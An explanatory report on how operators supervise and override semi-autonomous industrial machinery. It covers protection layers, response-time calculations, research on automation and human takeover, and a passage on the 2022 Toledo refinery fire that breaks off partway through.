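# Human intervention and emergency override in semi-autonomous industrial systems

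## What operators of self-running machinery do, and what stepping in requires

Refineries, power stations, mines and warehouses increasingly rely on semi-autonomous systems, machinery that chooses its own actions within limits people have set, while a person supervises. The automatic controller opens valves, steers trucks or adjusts furnaces without waiting for an instruction. Its operating limits are the conditions under which it may act and the actions it may take, and they can be as simple as a maximum level in a tank. The operator is the person who supervises, either in a control room or on the site.

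On an ordinary shift, the operator watches displays, answers alarms, adjusts targets and sends colleagues to look at equipment. When something goes wrong, the employer expects the operator to override the controller, which means to cancel or replace what it is doing. An override can be as simple as pressing a stop button, or it can be a takeover, in which the operator runs the process by hand. Whether the operator can do either in time depends on the plant and the fault, and engineers have ways of checking this in advance.

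### A tank and its layers of protection

At a chemical works, for example, a pump fills a tank with a flammable liquid. If the filling does not stop, the liquid spills onto the ground. Four layers of protection guard against this, and they act in order as the level rises.

The first layer is normal control, which consists of a level sensor, a computer and a valve on the inlet pipe. *Control systems*, a guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, lists the usual functions of such a system, including logging the state of the plant, displaying it to operators, giving them controls and running the process automatically. On most days, normal control is enough. If the sensor sticks or the valve jams, the level climbs until an alarm sounds. An alarm signals a condition that needs a timely response from the operator, and that response is the second layer.

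The third layer, set to act above the alarm level, is an interlock, an automatic device that blocks an action or shuts equipment down when a set condition is met. Where the hazard is serious, engineers build it as a safety instrumented system, with sensors, logic and valves separate from normal control. It brings the process to a safe state, in which the machinery can stay without causing harm. For the tank, this means the pump is off and the inlet is shut. The last layer is purely physical, either an overflow pipe that carries the excess to a catch tank or, on a pressurised vessel, a relief valve that the pressure itself opens.

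Engineers usually set the alarm to go off before the automatic shutdown so that a person has the first chance to respond. Bridges (2017), in *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, a paper from a safety consultancy, explains that a person can recognise a false alarm and avoid a needless shutdown. However, a person's response is less reliable than an automatic shutdown. According to HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, an ordinary alarm with an operator's response reduces risk by a factor of up to 10. The Process Safety Leadership Group (2009), in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, written after the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, likewise allows companies to assume a failure rate of one in ten at best. In its worked example, an automatic shutdown with a single sensor and a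 single valve, tested once a year, fails about four times in a thousand.

These figures multiply only if the layers are independent. Suppose normal control fails to stop the filling once in ten years. If the operator responds correctly to the alarm nine times in ten, the level reaches the interlock only once in a hundred years. But if the sensor that stuck also feeds the alarm, the alarm won't sound, and the level will reach the interlock once in ten years. HSE's laboratory, HSL (2016), found that a shared sensor, a shared valve or other demands on the operator's time can stop the operator from being a separate layer. Bridges adds that if an operator's own mistake started the trouble, the company should not count on that operator to correct it, since the tiredness or distraction behind the mistake may still be there.

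### Approving, watching and setting limits

People can have different roles in controlling the tank. The tank's computer might propose each opening of the inlet valve and wait for the operator to approve it (human in the loop). It might fill the tank by itself while the operator watches and can intervene (human on the loop). Or engineers might set the maximum level and filling rate beforehand and leave nobody watching.

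Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, warn that someone whose job is to approve decisions the computer has already made may add only the appearance of human judgement to an automatic process. Fixed limits suit machinery that runs too fast for people to intervene, such as the fuel injection in a car engine, but they are enough on their own only if engineers can specify in advance every situation in which the limits must hold. Most semi-autonomous plant falls between these two arrangements. An operator watches the machinery, and safety depends on whether that person can detect a failure and act before it causes damage.

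The same paper separates control from oversight, terms that laws and standards, including the EU's AI Act, tend to leave undefined. Control is what people do before or during operation to prevent a failure, such as programming the maximum level or shutting the valve as the tank fills. Oversight is either review after the event or a matter of management and policy, and it covers audits, accident reports and liability. A manager who reads the level log the morning after a spill is exercising oversight, but too late to prevent the spill. The distinction is less clear for operators, because Manheim and Homewood also describe "active oversight", in which a person monitors the system in real time and intervenes. They grant that this prevents harm only through some form of control. A company's promise of human oversight of its tank therefore means little unless the company can specify which valve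 would be closed, who would close it and how much time that person would have.

Interventions also differ in degree. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) uses "intervenability" for designs that let people change what an automated system is doing for a limited time, after which the automation resumes. Intervention in this sense lies between an emergency stop and reconfiguration. A person triggers an emergency stop by hand to avert or reduce harm, but it ends the process and restarting may be slow and costly, so people hesitate to use it. Reconfiguration changes the system permanently. Some truck drivers, for example, switch off an automatic braking system because it brakes needlessly when cars join the motorway in front of them, and then forget to switch it on again. A button that suspended the braking for a preset time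 would solve both problems. Herrmann sorts interventions into six levels by how much planning they require. The last column below applies each level to the tank.

| Level | What the person does | Herrmann's example | On the tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pauses the automation until a set time or event | Halting automatic parking while children pass | Hold the filling until a lorry has left |
| 2 | Takes over detailed control for a while | Driving by hand past roadworks | Work the inlet valve by hand |
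| 3 | Changes data, thresholds or rules temporarily | Slowing down through fine scenery | Lower the maximum level for one batch |
| 4 | Changes a setting to learn what happens | Raising a threshold to test a predictive alarm | Raise the pump's vibration threshold and watch the pump |
| 5 | Changes settings for a period to come | Cutting back watering for some days | Reduce the filling rate for the weekend |
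| 6 | Changes several linked processes, allowing for side effects | Delaying several household loads until the sun is back | Reschedule three tanks that share a pump |

Herrmann derived the levels from a psychological theory of how people plan their actions, without testing them, and found no complete interface of this kind in use. The levels also rank mental effort rather than urgency. When the tank is close to overflowing, the operator can use a stop, a pause or a takeover, but an experiment with the settings needs time to take effect. A pause helps only if the paused machinery is in a safe state. A half-full tank is safe to pause, but a reactor in the middle of a heat-producing reaction may not be.

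### Five requirements

To step in, an operator needs notice, understanding, time, authority and means. If any one is missing, the attempt fails. These five needs summarize the longer lists of requirements that safety regulators already use. The Process Safety Leadership Group, for example, divides the response to an alarm into observing, diagnosing, planning and acting. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007), which covers what staff do by hand during a fire at a nuclear plant, adds criteria for indications, training, staffing, communications and access to equipment.

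Notice means that a usable signal reaches someone who is there to receive it. An alarm fails this requirement if it sounds in an empty room or is buried among dozens of others, which is why the industry tries to limit how fast alarms arrive. Understanding means knowing what the signal indicates and which action will correct the problem. A good safety record can make this harder because, as the Process Safety Leadership Group points out, an operator on a well-run site may never have faced the situation before. Long stretches of automatic running may also erode skill. Bridges recommends a written troubleshooting guide for each critical alarm and enough practice to bring the chance of failing to act in time below one in ten, which may take a yearly drill for every operator on every such alarm.

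Operators also need authority to step in, which is easier to overlook because no instrument panel shows it. The Process Safety Leadership Group advises caution about counting an alarm as protection if the operator has to ask a supervisor before acting on it. Formal permission may not be enough either. Herrmann argues that many employees will dare to reject an AI system's output, for example by declining a maintenance job it has ordered, only if their organisation supports such decisions. Some limits on authority are deliberate, though. In *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects plant designs to let operators start a safety system but prevent them from cancelling a correct safety action.

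The means are the valve, switch, radio or tool that the operator uses to carry out the decision. The operator cannot rely on the equipment whose failure caused the emergency. If the inlet valve has jammed open, for example, a button meant to close it is no use. Bridges asks whether the person is strong enough to turn a manual valve, and whether they will be safe after turning it. According to the NRC manual, smoke, darkness or water on the floor may block the route to the equipment during a fire.

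### The time test

Time is the easiest requirement for engineers to quantify. The time available runs from the first usable sign of trouble until harm can no longer be prevented. The time needed is how long the operator takes to notice, diagnose, decide and act, plus how long the machinery takes to respond. An operator can count as a safeguard only if the time needed is less than the time available.

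Suppose the tank overflows at 100% and the alarm sounds at 80%. With the inlet jammed open, the level rises by 2% a minute, so the operator has 10 minutes to stop the flow. The operator takes 1 minute to notice the alarm, 4 to diagnose the problem, 1 to decide what to do and 3 to walk to a hand-operated valve. The process then takes 2 minutes to respond. The total is 11 minutes, so the tank overflows 1 minute before the flow stops, and the operator cannot serve as a safeguard even without making a mistake.

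Engineers can increase the time available or reduce the time needed. Lowering the alarm to 75% leaves 25% of the tank to fill, which takes 12.5 minutes. Slowing the pump to 1.6% a minute also gives 12.5 minutes, with the alarm at its original level. A second valve that the operator can close from the control room removes the walk and cuts the time needed to 8 minutes. In general, the alarm must sound below 100 − *rT* per cent, where *r* is the rise in per cent per minute and *T* is the time needed in minutes. For the original tank, that is 100 − 2 × 11, or 78%.

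Real tank farms use the same arithmetic. The Process Safety Leadership Group gives the example of a 20-metre fuel tank that takes in up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour. The automatic shutdown is allowed two minutes, during which 40 cubic metres can flow in and raise the level by 8 centimetres, so the shutdown level is set 8 centimetres below the overfill level. The operator is allowed five minutes, so the alarm is set another 20 centimetres lower. For another tank, which has no automatic shutdown, the company used 10 minutes, a cautious figure it adopted for all its tanks after measuring its response times in emergency exercises. Each alarm on that tank is therefore 40 centimetres below the next level up.

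The lower alarm leaves operators 12.5 minutes, a minute and a half more than the estimated 11 they need, but some responses may take longer than 12.5 minutes. *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (2024), a conference abstract from a US national laboratory, warns that single-figure estimates can hide the risk from differences among crews and plant conditions. *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application* (Coles, Baweja and Jefferson, 2024) therefore describes the quantity of interest as the probability that the time required exceeds the time available.

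If response times for the tank follow a bell curve around 11 minutes with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, about 23% of responses will take longer than 12.5 minutes. That is more than double the one-in-ten failure rate that British guidance allows for an alarm response, and it excludes wrong diagnoses. To reduce late responses to one in ten, operators would need about 13.6 minutes to respond, which would mean setting the alarm at roughly 73%.

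It is hard to say how much response times realistically vary, because drills leave out much of what causes delay. The NRC manual mentions locked doors, stiff handwheels, faulty radios, and differences in strength, memory and reaction to pressure. It also distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones: a crew that succeeds once in three attempts has shown only that the action is feasible, not that it is reliable. The commission asked six experts what margin to allow. In one exercise, they estimated how long a set of fire-response actions that took 24 minutes in an assumed demonstration would take in a real fire. Their estimates ranged from 28 to 46 minutes, and for one 4-minute step, closing a valve, from 5 to 14 minutes. The panel settled on an available time of at least twice the demonstrated time. Bridges has a similar rule for chemical plants: the time allowed for the response should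 be no more than half the time the process gives, and should exceed 10 minutes for work out in the plant or 5 minutes for work done wholly from the control room.

Both rules rest on expert judgement and experience. Doubling the time makes sense as cover for events that the bell curve above omits, such as a wrong first diagnosis, though it would be far too generous under the curve alone. For the tank, the panel's factor of two gives 22 minutes and puts the alarm at 56%. But an alarm at that level would sound during ordinary filling, and operators would soon learn to ignore it. The valve in the control room is a better solution, because doubling 8 minutes puts the alarm at 68%. If even that alarm interferes with normal work, the interlock should do the job instead of the operator.

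The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects automatic systems to deal with any fault that develops in less than about 30 minutes, and expects the plant to need no human action during that period. International guidance cited by ONR gives example allowances of 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant. The allowance is long because faults in a power reactor can be hard to diagnose, and operators of simpler facilities may argue for a shorter one.

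Regulators also differ on when to start counting the time available to the operator. ONR counts from when the operator realizes that action is needed, while the association of western European nuclear regulators counts from the initiating event. If the tank's inlet jams open at 60%, the second method gives 20 minutes until the overflow, including 10 minutes before any alarm sounds.

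## Bainbridge's argument about automation and the experiments that tested it

An estimate of response time assumes an operator who is paying attention, understands the process and can still run it by hand. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation undermines all three. She wrote mainly about process plants, where she thought it ironic that a more advanced control system may depend more on the person supervising it. Researchers have since tested parts of her argument, mostly with students at computer screens. The few tests with professional crews in realistic simulators have produced different results, and researchers still disagree about why.

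### What designers leave to people

A designer who regards people as unreliable will automate as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary mix with little support for any of them. The remaining duties are usually to check the automatic controller and, when it fails, to take over or call someone more experienced.

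Bainbridge, citing vigilance research from around 1950, held that after about half an hour even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor it, and somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. A traditional way to keep operators attentive was to make them log the readings, but people can copy figures without taking them in.

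Judging the controller's decisions is harder still. A company installs a computer because it can process more variables than a person, faster and by more exact criteria, so the operator cannot check its decisions in real time and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. But if human judgement was too poor to make the decisions, there is little reason to trust it to approve them.

A controller that works well can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a controller is keeping a tank at a constant level and the tank springs a leak, the controller opens the inlet further, and the level display stays steady until the inlet is fully open and cannot keep up. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a similar case in a Boeing 747. The autopilot compensated for a failing engine, so the pilots did not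 notice the problem until the autopilot gave out and the jet fell thousands of feet.

### Why taking over is hard

An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots, corrects too much and leaves the process swinging around the target. Bainbridge argued that fine judgement of the size and timing of these actions deteriorates without use, so an expert who has only monitored the plant for a long time may control it like a novice. They may also be unable to tell whether the swings come from the original fault or from their own corrections. Operators have to take over when the plant is already behaving abnormally and needs better control than usual.

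Operators gradually lose their knowledge of the process for a similar reason. People recall most easily what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. They remember little of what they are taught in a classroom if they don't practice it. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation would have no way to acquire those skills.

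Even a skilled operator needs a current picture of the process. Someone running a plant by hand remembers the latest readings and has also worked out what the plant is likely to do and what they will do next. Building this picture takes time, so operators on manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly has to take over from an automatic controller has no such period, and must either act on very little information or lose time catching up. A drill may not reveal this delay if the participants know that a fault is coming and have been following the process closely.

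### Bainbridge's remedies

Bainbridge's remedies depend on how quickly the process fails and whether it can safely stop. If shutdown is simple and inexpensive, it should be automatic. If the process can keep running for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, manual shutdown is acceptable. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she concluded that they should not build the plant. For failures of intermediate speed, operators can gain time with responses they can make without thinking, which takes frequent practice on a realistic simulator.

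Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period each shift to maintain their skills. If a company dismissed this idea, it would have to provide a simulator. A primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training should teach general strategies rather than set responses.

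Bainbridge also found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend her criticism to training and procedures in general, with the Boeing 737 MAX as an example. Boeing insisted that pilots of earlier 737s needed no further training. In two fatal accidents, software that nobody had told the pilots about then put the plane into a nose-dive, and no procedure had been written for the situation.

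In the control room, Bainbridge also favoured directly wired instruments for the main readings, so that operators would still have them if the computer failed, and, if necessary, alarms to monitor other alarms. She wanted automatic systems to fail obviously and to report unusual movements. On the leaking tank, a warning that the inlet was opening further than normal would reveal the leak long before the level fell.

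Operators who deal with frequent alarms get practice from their ordinary work, while those on the most reliable plants get almost none. The most successful automation may therefore need the greatest investment in training, even though training seems least necessary there. Bainbridge could not say how much investment is needed, because she argued mainly from research on skill and memory. Her paper contains no measurement of how much worse a takeover becomes after a given period of automatic running.

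### How long people can watch

The half-hour limit comes from the British psychologist Norman Mackworth. In his best-known test, people watched a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps and reported the rare double steps. They missed more double steps after the first half hour but still caught most of them. Bainbridge's conclusion that such monitoring is "humanly impossible" therefore goes further than the experiments support, though even a moderate rise in missed signals is serious if the signal is the only warning of a fire.

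Psychologists also disagree about what causes the decline. Watchers may lose sensitivity, becoming worse at telling a signal from the background, or they may see it just as well as before but become less willing to report it because they have learned that signals are rare. Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that a loss of sensitivity does not always explain the decline. Fraulini and colleagues (2017), in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings discussed in Thomson et al*, replied that the experiment behind this claim used an unsuitable task and did not account for earlier work on expectancy and individual differences.

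If operators no longer perceive a signal well, making it brighter or louder helps. If they have stopped expecting it, more frequent signals might help, and people have often proposed adding artificial ones. Bainbridge warned against faking failures of the controller for this purpose, because operators would then stop trusting it. Most control rooms rely on alarms rather than unaided watching, so these experiments matter chiefly for faults that no alarm covers.

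### Experiments on recovery after automation fails

Researchers describe operators who no longer act directly on a process as "out of the loop". In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how this affects people by giving them different amounts of computer help with a single task and then taking it away. Participants who had received more help recovered less well and understood the situation less clearly. Intermediate levels of automation seemed to reduce these problems.

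Kaber and Endsley followed this with a more detailed experiment. Thirty university students had to remove coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached a deadline at its centre. The boxes moved at different speeds, and there were always more than the students could remove, so they had to choose which to remove. They received a reward for each box they removed and a penalty for each one that reached the deadline.

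The researchers divided the work into monitoring, generating options, choosing between them and carrying out the choice. By assigning each part to the student, the computer or both, they created ten levels between manual control and full automation. Every student completed four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation cut out three times at random and left the student in manual control for a minute. In the other two, the researchers froze the screen three times and asked the student what was happening.

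Students recovered most slowly at two levels that let them line up boxes in advance for the computer to process. Kaber and Endsley suggest that these students were concentrating on future tasks and so lost track of what was happening at the time. Students recovered better when they carried out each action themselves. But the results do not show a steady decline from manual control to full automation, and no single level was best on every measure. Students understood priorities and progress better when the computer made the choices or shared in them, apparently because they had less to do. One of the two levels with the slowest recovery also let the fewest boxes through in normal running.

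Larger claims rest on a meta-analysis that Linda Onnasch led in 2014. Its prediction, called the lumberjack effect, is that a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works properly, but makes performance worse when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, summarize this with the image of a tree that falls harder the taller it is. The degree of automation is higher if the machine does more of a task or also handles its later stages, such as choosing and carrying out actions.

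The meta-analysis covered 18 experiments. For each one, the researchers ranked the conditions from least to most automated and compared this order with the ranking of the results. They measured the agreement with Kendall's tau, which is +1 if results improve at every step up in automation, −1 if they worsen at every step, and near zero if there is no trend. It averaged +0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for manual performance after the automation failed. For situation awareness, meaning how well people understood what the system was doing, it averaged −0.29.

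Recovery suffered most when the automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. Six experiments covered this change. Not all of them measured manual performance after a failure, but the average among those that did was −0.90. This suggests that if a plant depends on people to take over, they should keep making at least some of the decisions about what to do, even if the computer gathers and interprets the data.

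A tau of −0.34 shows the direction of the effect but not its size. The same value could reflect a delay of one second or one minute, so engineers cannot add it to their estimate of the time needed. The researchers also counted only statistically significant differences, which discards much of the information in small experiments. In 14 of the 18 experiments, the participants were students.

### Professional crews in nuclear simulators

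Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear control rooms, challenged that last point at length. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they singled out the four experiments in the meta-analysis that used military personnel, air traffic controllers or airline pilots. These showed no consistent pattern. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, measured manual performance after the automation failed, and it found no significant effect. The meta-analysis therefore contained very little evidence either way about professionals.

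Their main evidence is an experiment with licensed operating crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole nuclear plant. Eight crews worked through procedures with a computerized system at four levels of automation, the lowest of them manual. During each scenario, a valve in the pressure relief system stuck open. The crew had to notice the failure and close another valve to isolate the faulty one, first during a routine test and again when later disturbances brought the faulty valve back into use.

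Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, report that more automation neither made the crews worse at handling the failure nor reduced their workload. Situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of the prediction. However, their slides for a 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, show that operators reported more difficulty staying in the loop at higher levels of automation, and this effect was statistically significant.

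The same slides cover three other nuclear studies:

- In a French simulator, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on failure performance, awareness or workload. Most participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, and they worked alone instead of in crews.
- In a 2009 experiment, automation took a plant from a cold start to 50% power, and operators helped when systems failed. A search for moments when they had fallen out of the loop produced 17 probable cases, against 127 in which they had not. After experts had examined the 17, the researchers concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent.
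- In a 1998 study, experts had classified six realistic scenarios by level of automation. When Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to reproduce the classification from records of what the automatic devices had done, almost any ranking was possible, depending on the formula.

The 1998 result raises doubts about whether "more automation" has a definite meaning in a real plant, where interlocks, controllers and automatic sequences all operate at once. Several airlines reached the same view and abandoned policies that defined fixed levels of automation, because pilots combine autopilot functions in ways that do not form a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found such levels useful, and nobody said yes.

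Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues accept that realistic studies are badly needed but deny that this one properly tested their prediction. A relief valve failed while the automated procedure system kept working, and a working procedure system might well help a crew deal with a broken valve. Testing the lumberjack effect would require the procedure system itself to disappear or recommend a wrong step. They also point out that the experiment had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance during the failure.

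Their other objections concern measurement. The awareness test asked operators to rate how important various plant readings were, but an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Eight crews may also be too few to reveal a difference. The operators' own reports of difficulty fit the prediction and deserved more weight than they received.

In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and kept their conclusion. In response to the criticism that they had tested too few crews, they added data from two more scenarios, which gave them a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they were looking for. They still found no significant effect on response time or task performance. This answers the criticism about sample size well, but more data of the same kind cannot show what happens when the procedure system itself fails.

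Both sides are partly right, because they studied different emergencies. An operator with a jammed valve and a working controller faces the same situation as the nuclear crews. An operator whose controller has frozen or is acting on a false reading is in a situation closer to that of the students. The nuclear results are a good reason not to assume that automation slows trained crews in the first situation, but they are little reassurance about the second.

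### What differs between the laboratory and the control room

The student and nuclear experiments differ in almost everything except their subject, so it is hard to tell which difference produced the opposite results.

| | Kaber and Endsley | Jamieson and Skraaning |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 30 university students, working alone | Eight crews of licensed operators |
| Task | Removing moving boxes from a screen | Carrying out procedures on a simulated nuclear plant |
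| What failed | The automation | A valve in the plant |
| Handling of the failure | Slower after students had lined up tasks for the computer | No significant effect of automation |
| Awareness | Better when the computer chose or helped to choose | Better with more automation |

Students can learn a laboratory task in a few hours, and have no deeper knowledge to fall back on when the computer stops. Licensed operators know the plant, have written procedures and work with colleagues who may notice what they miss. Any of these could protect them from the effects Bainbridge described. Jamieson and Skraaning go further and argue that complex plants differ in kind from simple tasks, so results from one may not apply to the other at all.

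Neither setting reproduces an ordinary shift in a plant. The students lost their automation three times in ten minutes. The nuclear crews met a stuck valve in every scenario and probably expected one by the fourth, although crews still varied in how soon they found the solution, and some did not find it. In a real plant, the controller may run for years between serious failures, which gives boredom, fading skill and misplaced trust far longer to develop. Both kinds of experiment may therefore underestimate the problem.

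The two experiments roughly agree only on awareness, and that result contradicts the simplest version of Bainbridge's argument. Automation can free people to follow what is happening. Whether they do probably depends on what else they have to do, and a control room with few staff and many duties has plenty of distractions.

### Taking control of a ship from the shore

Some of the newest measurements of takeover come from remotely supervised ships and boats, and *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) reviews them. Early experiments with highly automated inland vessels suggest that a takeover will often last more than 20 seconds, even in simplified scenarios. A vessel travelling at 10 knots covers about 100 metres in that time.

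In another study, operators supervising three vessels performed worse than those supervising one. The outcome of a takeover also depended on whether operators had 20 or 60 seconds to respond. A lack of decision support made the effect worse. Together, the two studies imply that 20 seconds is too short for a person to be a dependable safeguard, though the vessels and tasks differed. Christensen and colleagues know of no published demonstration that one operator can reliably supervise several vessels under realistic conditions.

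One survey estimated that crews on conventional merchant ships need several minutes to respond and regain awareness, including the walk to the controls, though the estimates varied widely. Crews at sea often have several minutes before a hazard becomes critical, so a slow response may still be fast enough. There is much less time to respond on a small automated boat in a busy harbour.

### Which remedies have worked in tests

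Practice is the remedy with the least direct evidence. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis trained participants beforehand on failures of the automation. Licensed nuclear crews performed well, which is consistent with training protecting people, but those crews differed from students in many other ways. Bainbridge cites studies in which simple pictures of a control panel taught people to recognize faults visible in a steady set of readings. Trainees needed a dynamic simulator to learn to recognize faults that appear as changes over time. None of these studies measured how fast manual skill fades, or whether a short period of hands-on control in each shift would preserve it.

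Intermediate automation has a better but mixed record. Kaber and Endsley found that students recovered better if they still carried out actions themselves, but some intermediate levels were among the worst for recovery. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports an experiment in which pilots flew with no automation, partial automation or full automation of a weapons task. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, and the pilot decided whether to fire. Pilots responded faster on a separate monitoring task with partial automation than with full automation. This supports leaving the final decision to a person, at least where the person has time to make it. The meta-analysis also supports this, but it found no level that brought the benefits of automation without making recovery worse.

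Better displays might help operators rebuild their picture of the process. In a 2021 talk for NASA, Wickens said that transparency, or showing people what the automation is doing and why, can reduce the harm when it fails. The meta-analysis found no relation between the type of display and recovery, but it included too few experiments to rule one out. Bainbridge argued that people remember information better if they have had to think about it, so an effortless display may speed up reactions in the short term but leave operators knowing less about the plant.

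Computer advice can make an operator's job harder. In a 1980 study that Bainbridge cites, operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer's suggestions only added to their workload. Other early experiments suggest that help is useful when people are busy. Manual control gave better results with a single simple control loop, but people did better with an autopilot in a cockpit simulator, where the work was more demanding.

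Christensen and colleagues tried using AI differently, to keep a boat safe until the operator has taken over. A fast detector alerts the operator when something is unusual. A vision-language model, an AI system that interprets images and text, then uses the camera image to select one cautious manoeuvre from a set of paths already checked to be over water, or to hold the boat in place. The operator can override the model at any moment with a joystick.

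On 40 harbour scenes, models that answered in under 10 seconds interpreted the hazards nearly as well as slower ones. Their choices matched human judgements better than rules based on geometry alone did, and kept the boat further from fires. The researchers also ran the full sequence on the water, from alert to manoeuvre to human control. A person may need more than 20 seconds to take over, so an answer within 10 could be valuable. However, they tested only one vessel at a time, so they have not shown that the system would help an operator responsible for three.

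## The Toledo refinery fire of 2022: alarms that came too fast to use

The takeover experiments gave people one or two failures at a time. On 20 September 2022, operators at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, faced failures in several connected units for almost 12 hours, while their control system sounded 3,712 alarms. That evening, a fire killed two brothers, Ben and Max Morrissey, who were draining a vessel full of flammable liquid. Control room operators could have cut off the liquid by closing one valve, which they had opened about an hour earlier. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) reconstructs the day almost minute by minute.

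### From a water level to a fire

The refinery's crude tower heats crude oil and separates it by boiling point. Naphtha, a light and highly flammable liquid, leaves the top as vapour, condenses and collects in the overhead drum. From there it normally flows to the hydrotreater and to a gas plant, where it absorbs sulphur compounds from gas in an absorber tower. The cleaned gas goes on to the fuel gas drum, which supplies the refinery's furnaces and boilers. This drum normally holds only gas. Liquid that passes through it to a furnace can put out the flame and cause an explosion.

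The trouble began on the evening of 19 September, when an operator partly closed a valve and water built up in the bottom of the overhead drum. The refinery had recently fitted a new instrument to measure this water. Water spilled into the naphtha at a reading of 69% on the new instrument, compared with 100% on the old one, and nobody had told the operators. The reading levelled off at 69% shortly before midnight, and water flowed out with the naphtha.

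The water disturbed the gas plant, where automatic level controls opened their valves to remove the extra liquid. This raised the pressure in the hydrotreater's heat exchangers. A relief valve opened at about 3:20 a.m. and again just after 7 a.m., when a second one began opening and shutting so violently that the pipework shook. At 8:12 a drain line broke off. About 29 tonnes of naphtha escaped but did not ignite. Staff shut down the hydrotreater and put the gas plant into bypass.

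Naphtha from the crude tower could now go only to storage, through a valve too small for the flow during an upset. The staff considered the gas plant bypassed, but they had not isolated it, and an open gas line still connected the absorber tower to the fuel gas drum. The crude tower stayed unstable all day, and its pressure rose high enough to open relief valves 11 times.

The night shift arrived at about 4:30 p.m. At 4:56, a control room operator, known at the refinery as a board operator, began cutting off the light crude oil to reduce the amount of naphtha. The change was too abrupt. The tower overheated, and the level in the overhead drum rose from 47% to 89% in about five minutes. An overflow could have sent liquid into a compressor and shut down another unit, so the board operators decided to send the naphtha to the idle gas plant.

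| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:41 | Board operators open the valve that sends naphtha to the gas plant |
| 5:53 | Two high-level alarms sound for the absorber tower |
| 6:06 | A board operator temporarily hides both alarms |
| 6:09 | The tower starts to overflow through the gas line into the fuel gas drum |
| 6:10 | High-level alarms sound for the drum |
| 6:15 | A second, more urgent level alarm sounds for the drum |
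| 6:16–6:17 | A board operator radios the outside operators, who start draining the drum |
| 6:20 | A furnace gives off black smoke as naphtha reaches it |
| 6:27 | The refinery coordinator orders a shutdown of the refinery |
| 6:32 | The brothers open two small valves that release liquid onto the ground |
| About 6:38 | They open a larger valve meant for maintenance |
| 6:46 | The vapour ignites, probably at a nearby furnace |
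| 7:04 | A board operator realizes where the naphtha is coming from and closes the valve to the gas plant |

The drains could not empty the drum fast enough. BP estimated that the line to the flare system, the only closed route, could carry about 9,800 barrels a day. The flow into the gas plant exceeded 18,700 barrels a day, the most its meter could show. The outside operators also opened a drain to the sewer, but the drum kept overflowing.

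The brothers did not know that the control room had sent naphtha to the gas plant. Liquid in the drum was usually a nonflammable mixture of water and amine, a chemical that removes hydrogen sulphide from gas. The night supervisor believed they were draining amine, and the Board thinks the brothers may have thought so too. They wore breathing apparatus, which protects against the toxic gas that amine can release but not against a fire.

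Two level instruments on the drum could have revealed the mistake. One used radar and showed liquid at the top of the instrument's range. The other inferred the level from the liquid's weight, and engineers had calibrated it for amine and water. Naphtha weighs about two-thirds as much, so this instrument's reading stopped at 67%. A large gap between the two readings meant that the liquid was probably naphtha, but the refinery had no alarm for this. When the brothers opened a valve on the second instrument's pipework, its reading dropped to zero. A board operator thought this meant the level might be falling, although the drum was still full.

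### What the alarms did to the response

The 3,712 alarms sounded between 6:50 a.m. and 6:49 p.m., an average of one every 12 seconds. They all came to a console that one person normally staffed, though two people shared it that evening. One had worked alone in the control room for less than a month, and the other, who had six years' experience, had come in to help.

An alarm flood occurs when more alarms arrive than one operator can handle, commonly more than 10 in 10 minutes. Between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m., the rate fell below 10 alarms in only two 10-minute periods. On the night shift before the fire, it ranged from 24 to 281 alarms in 10 minutes.

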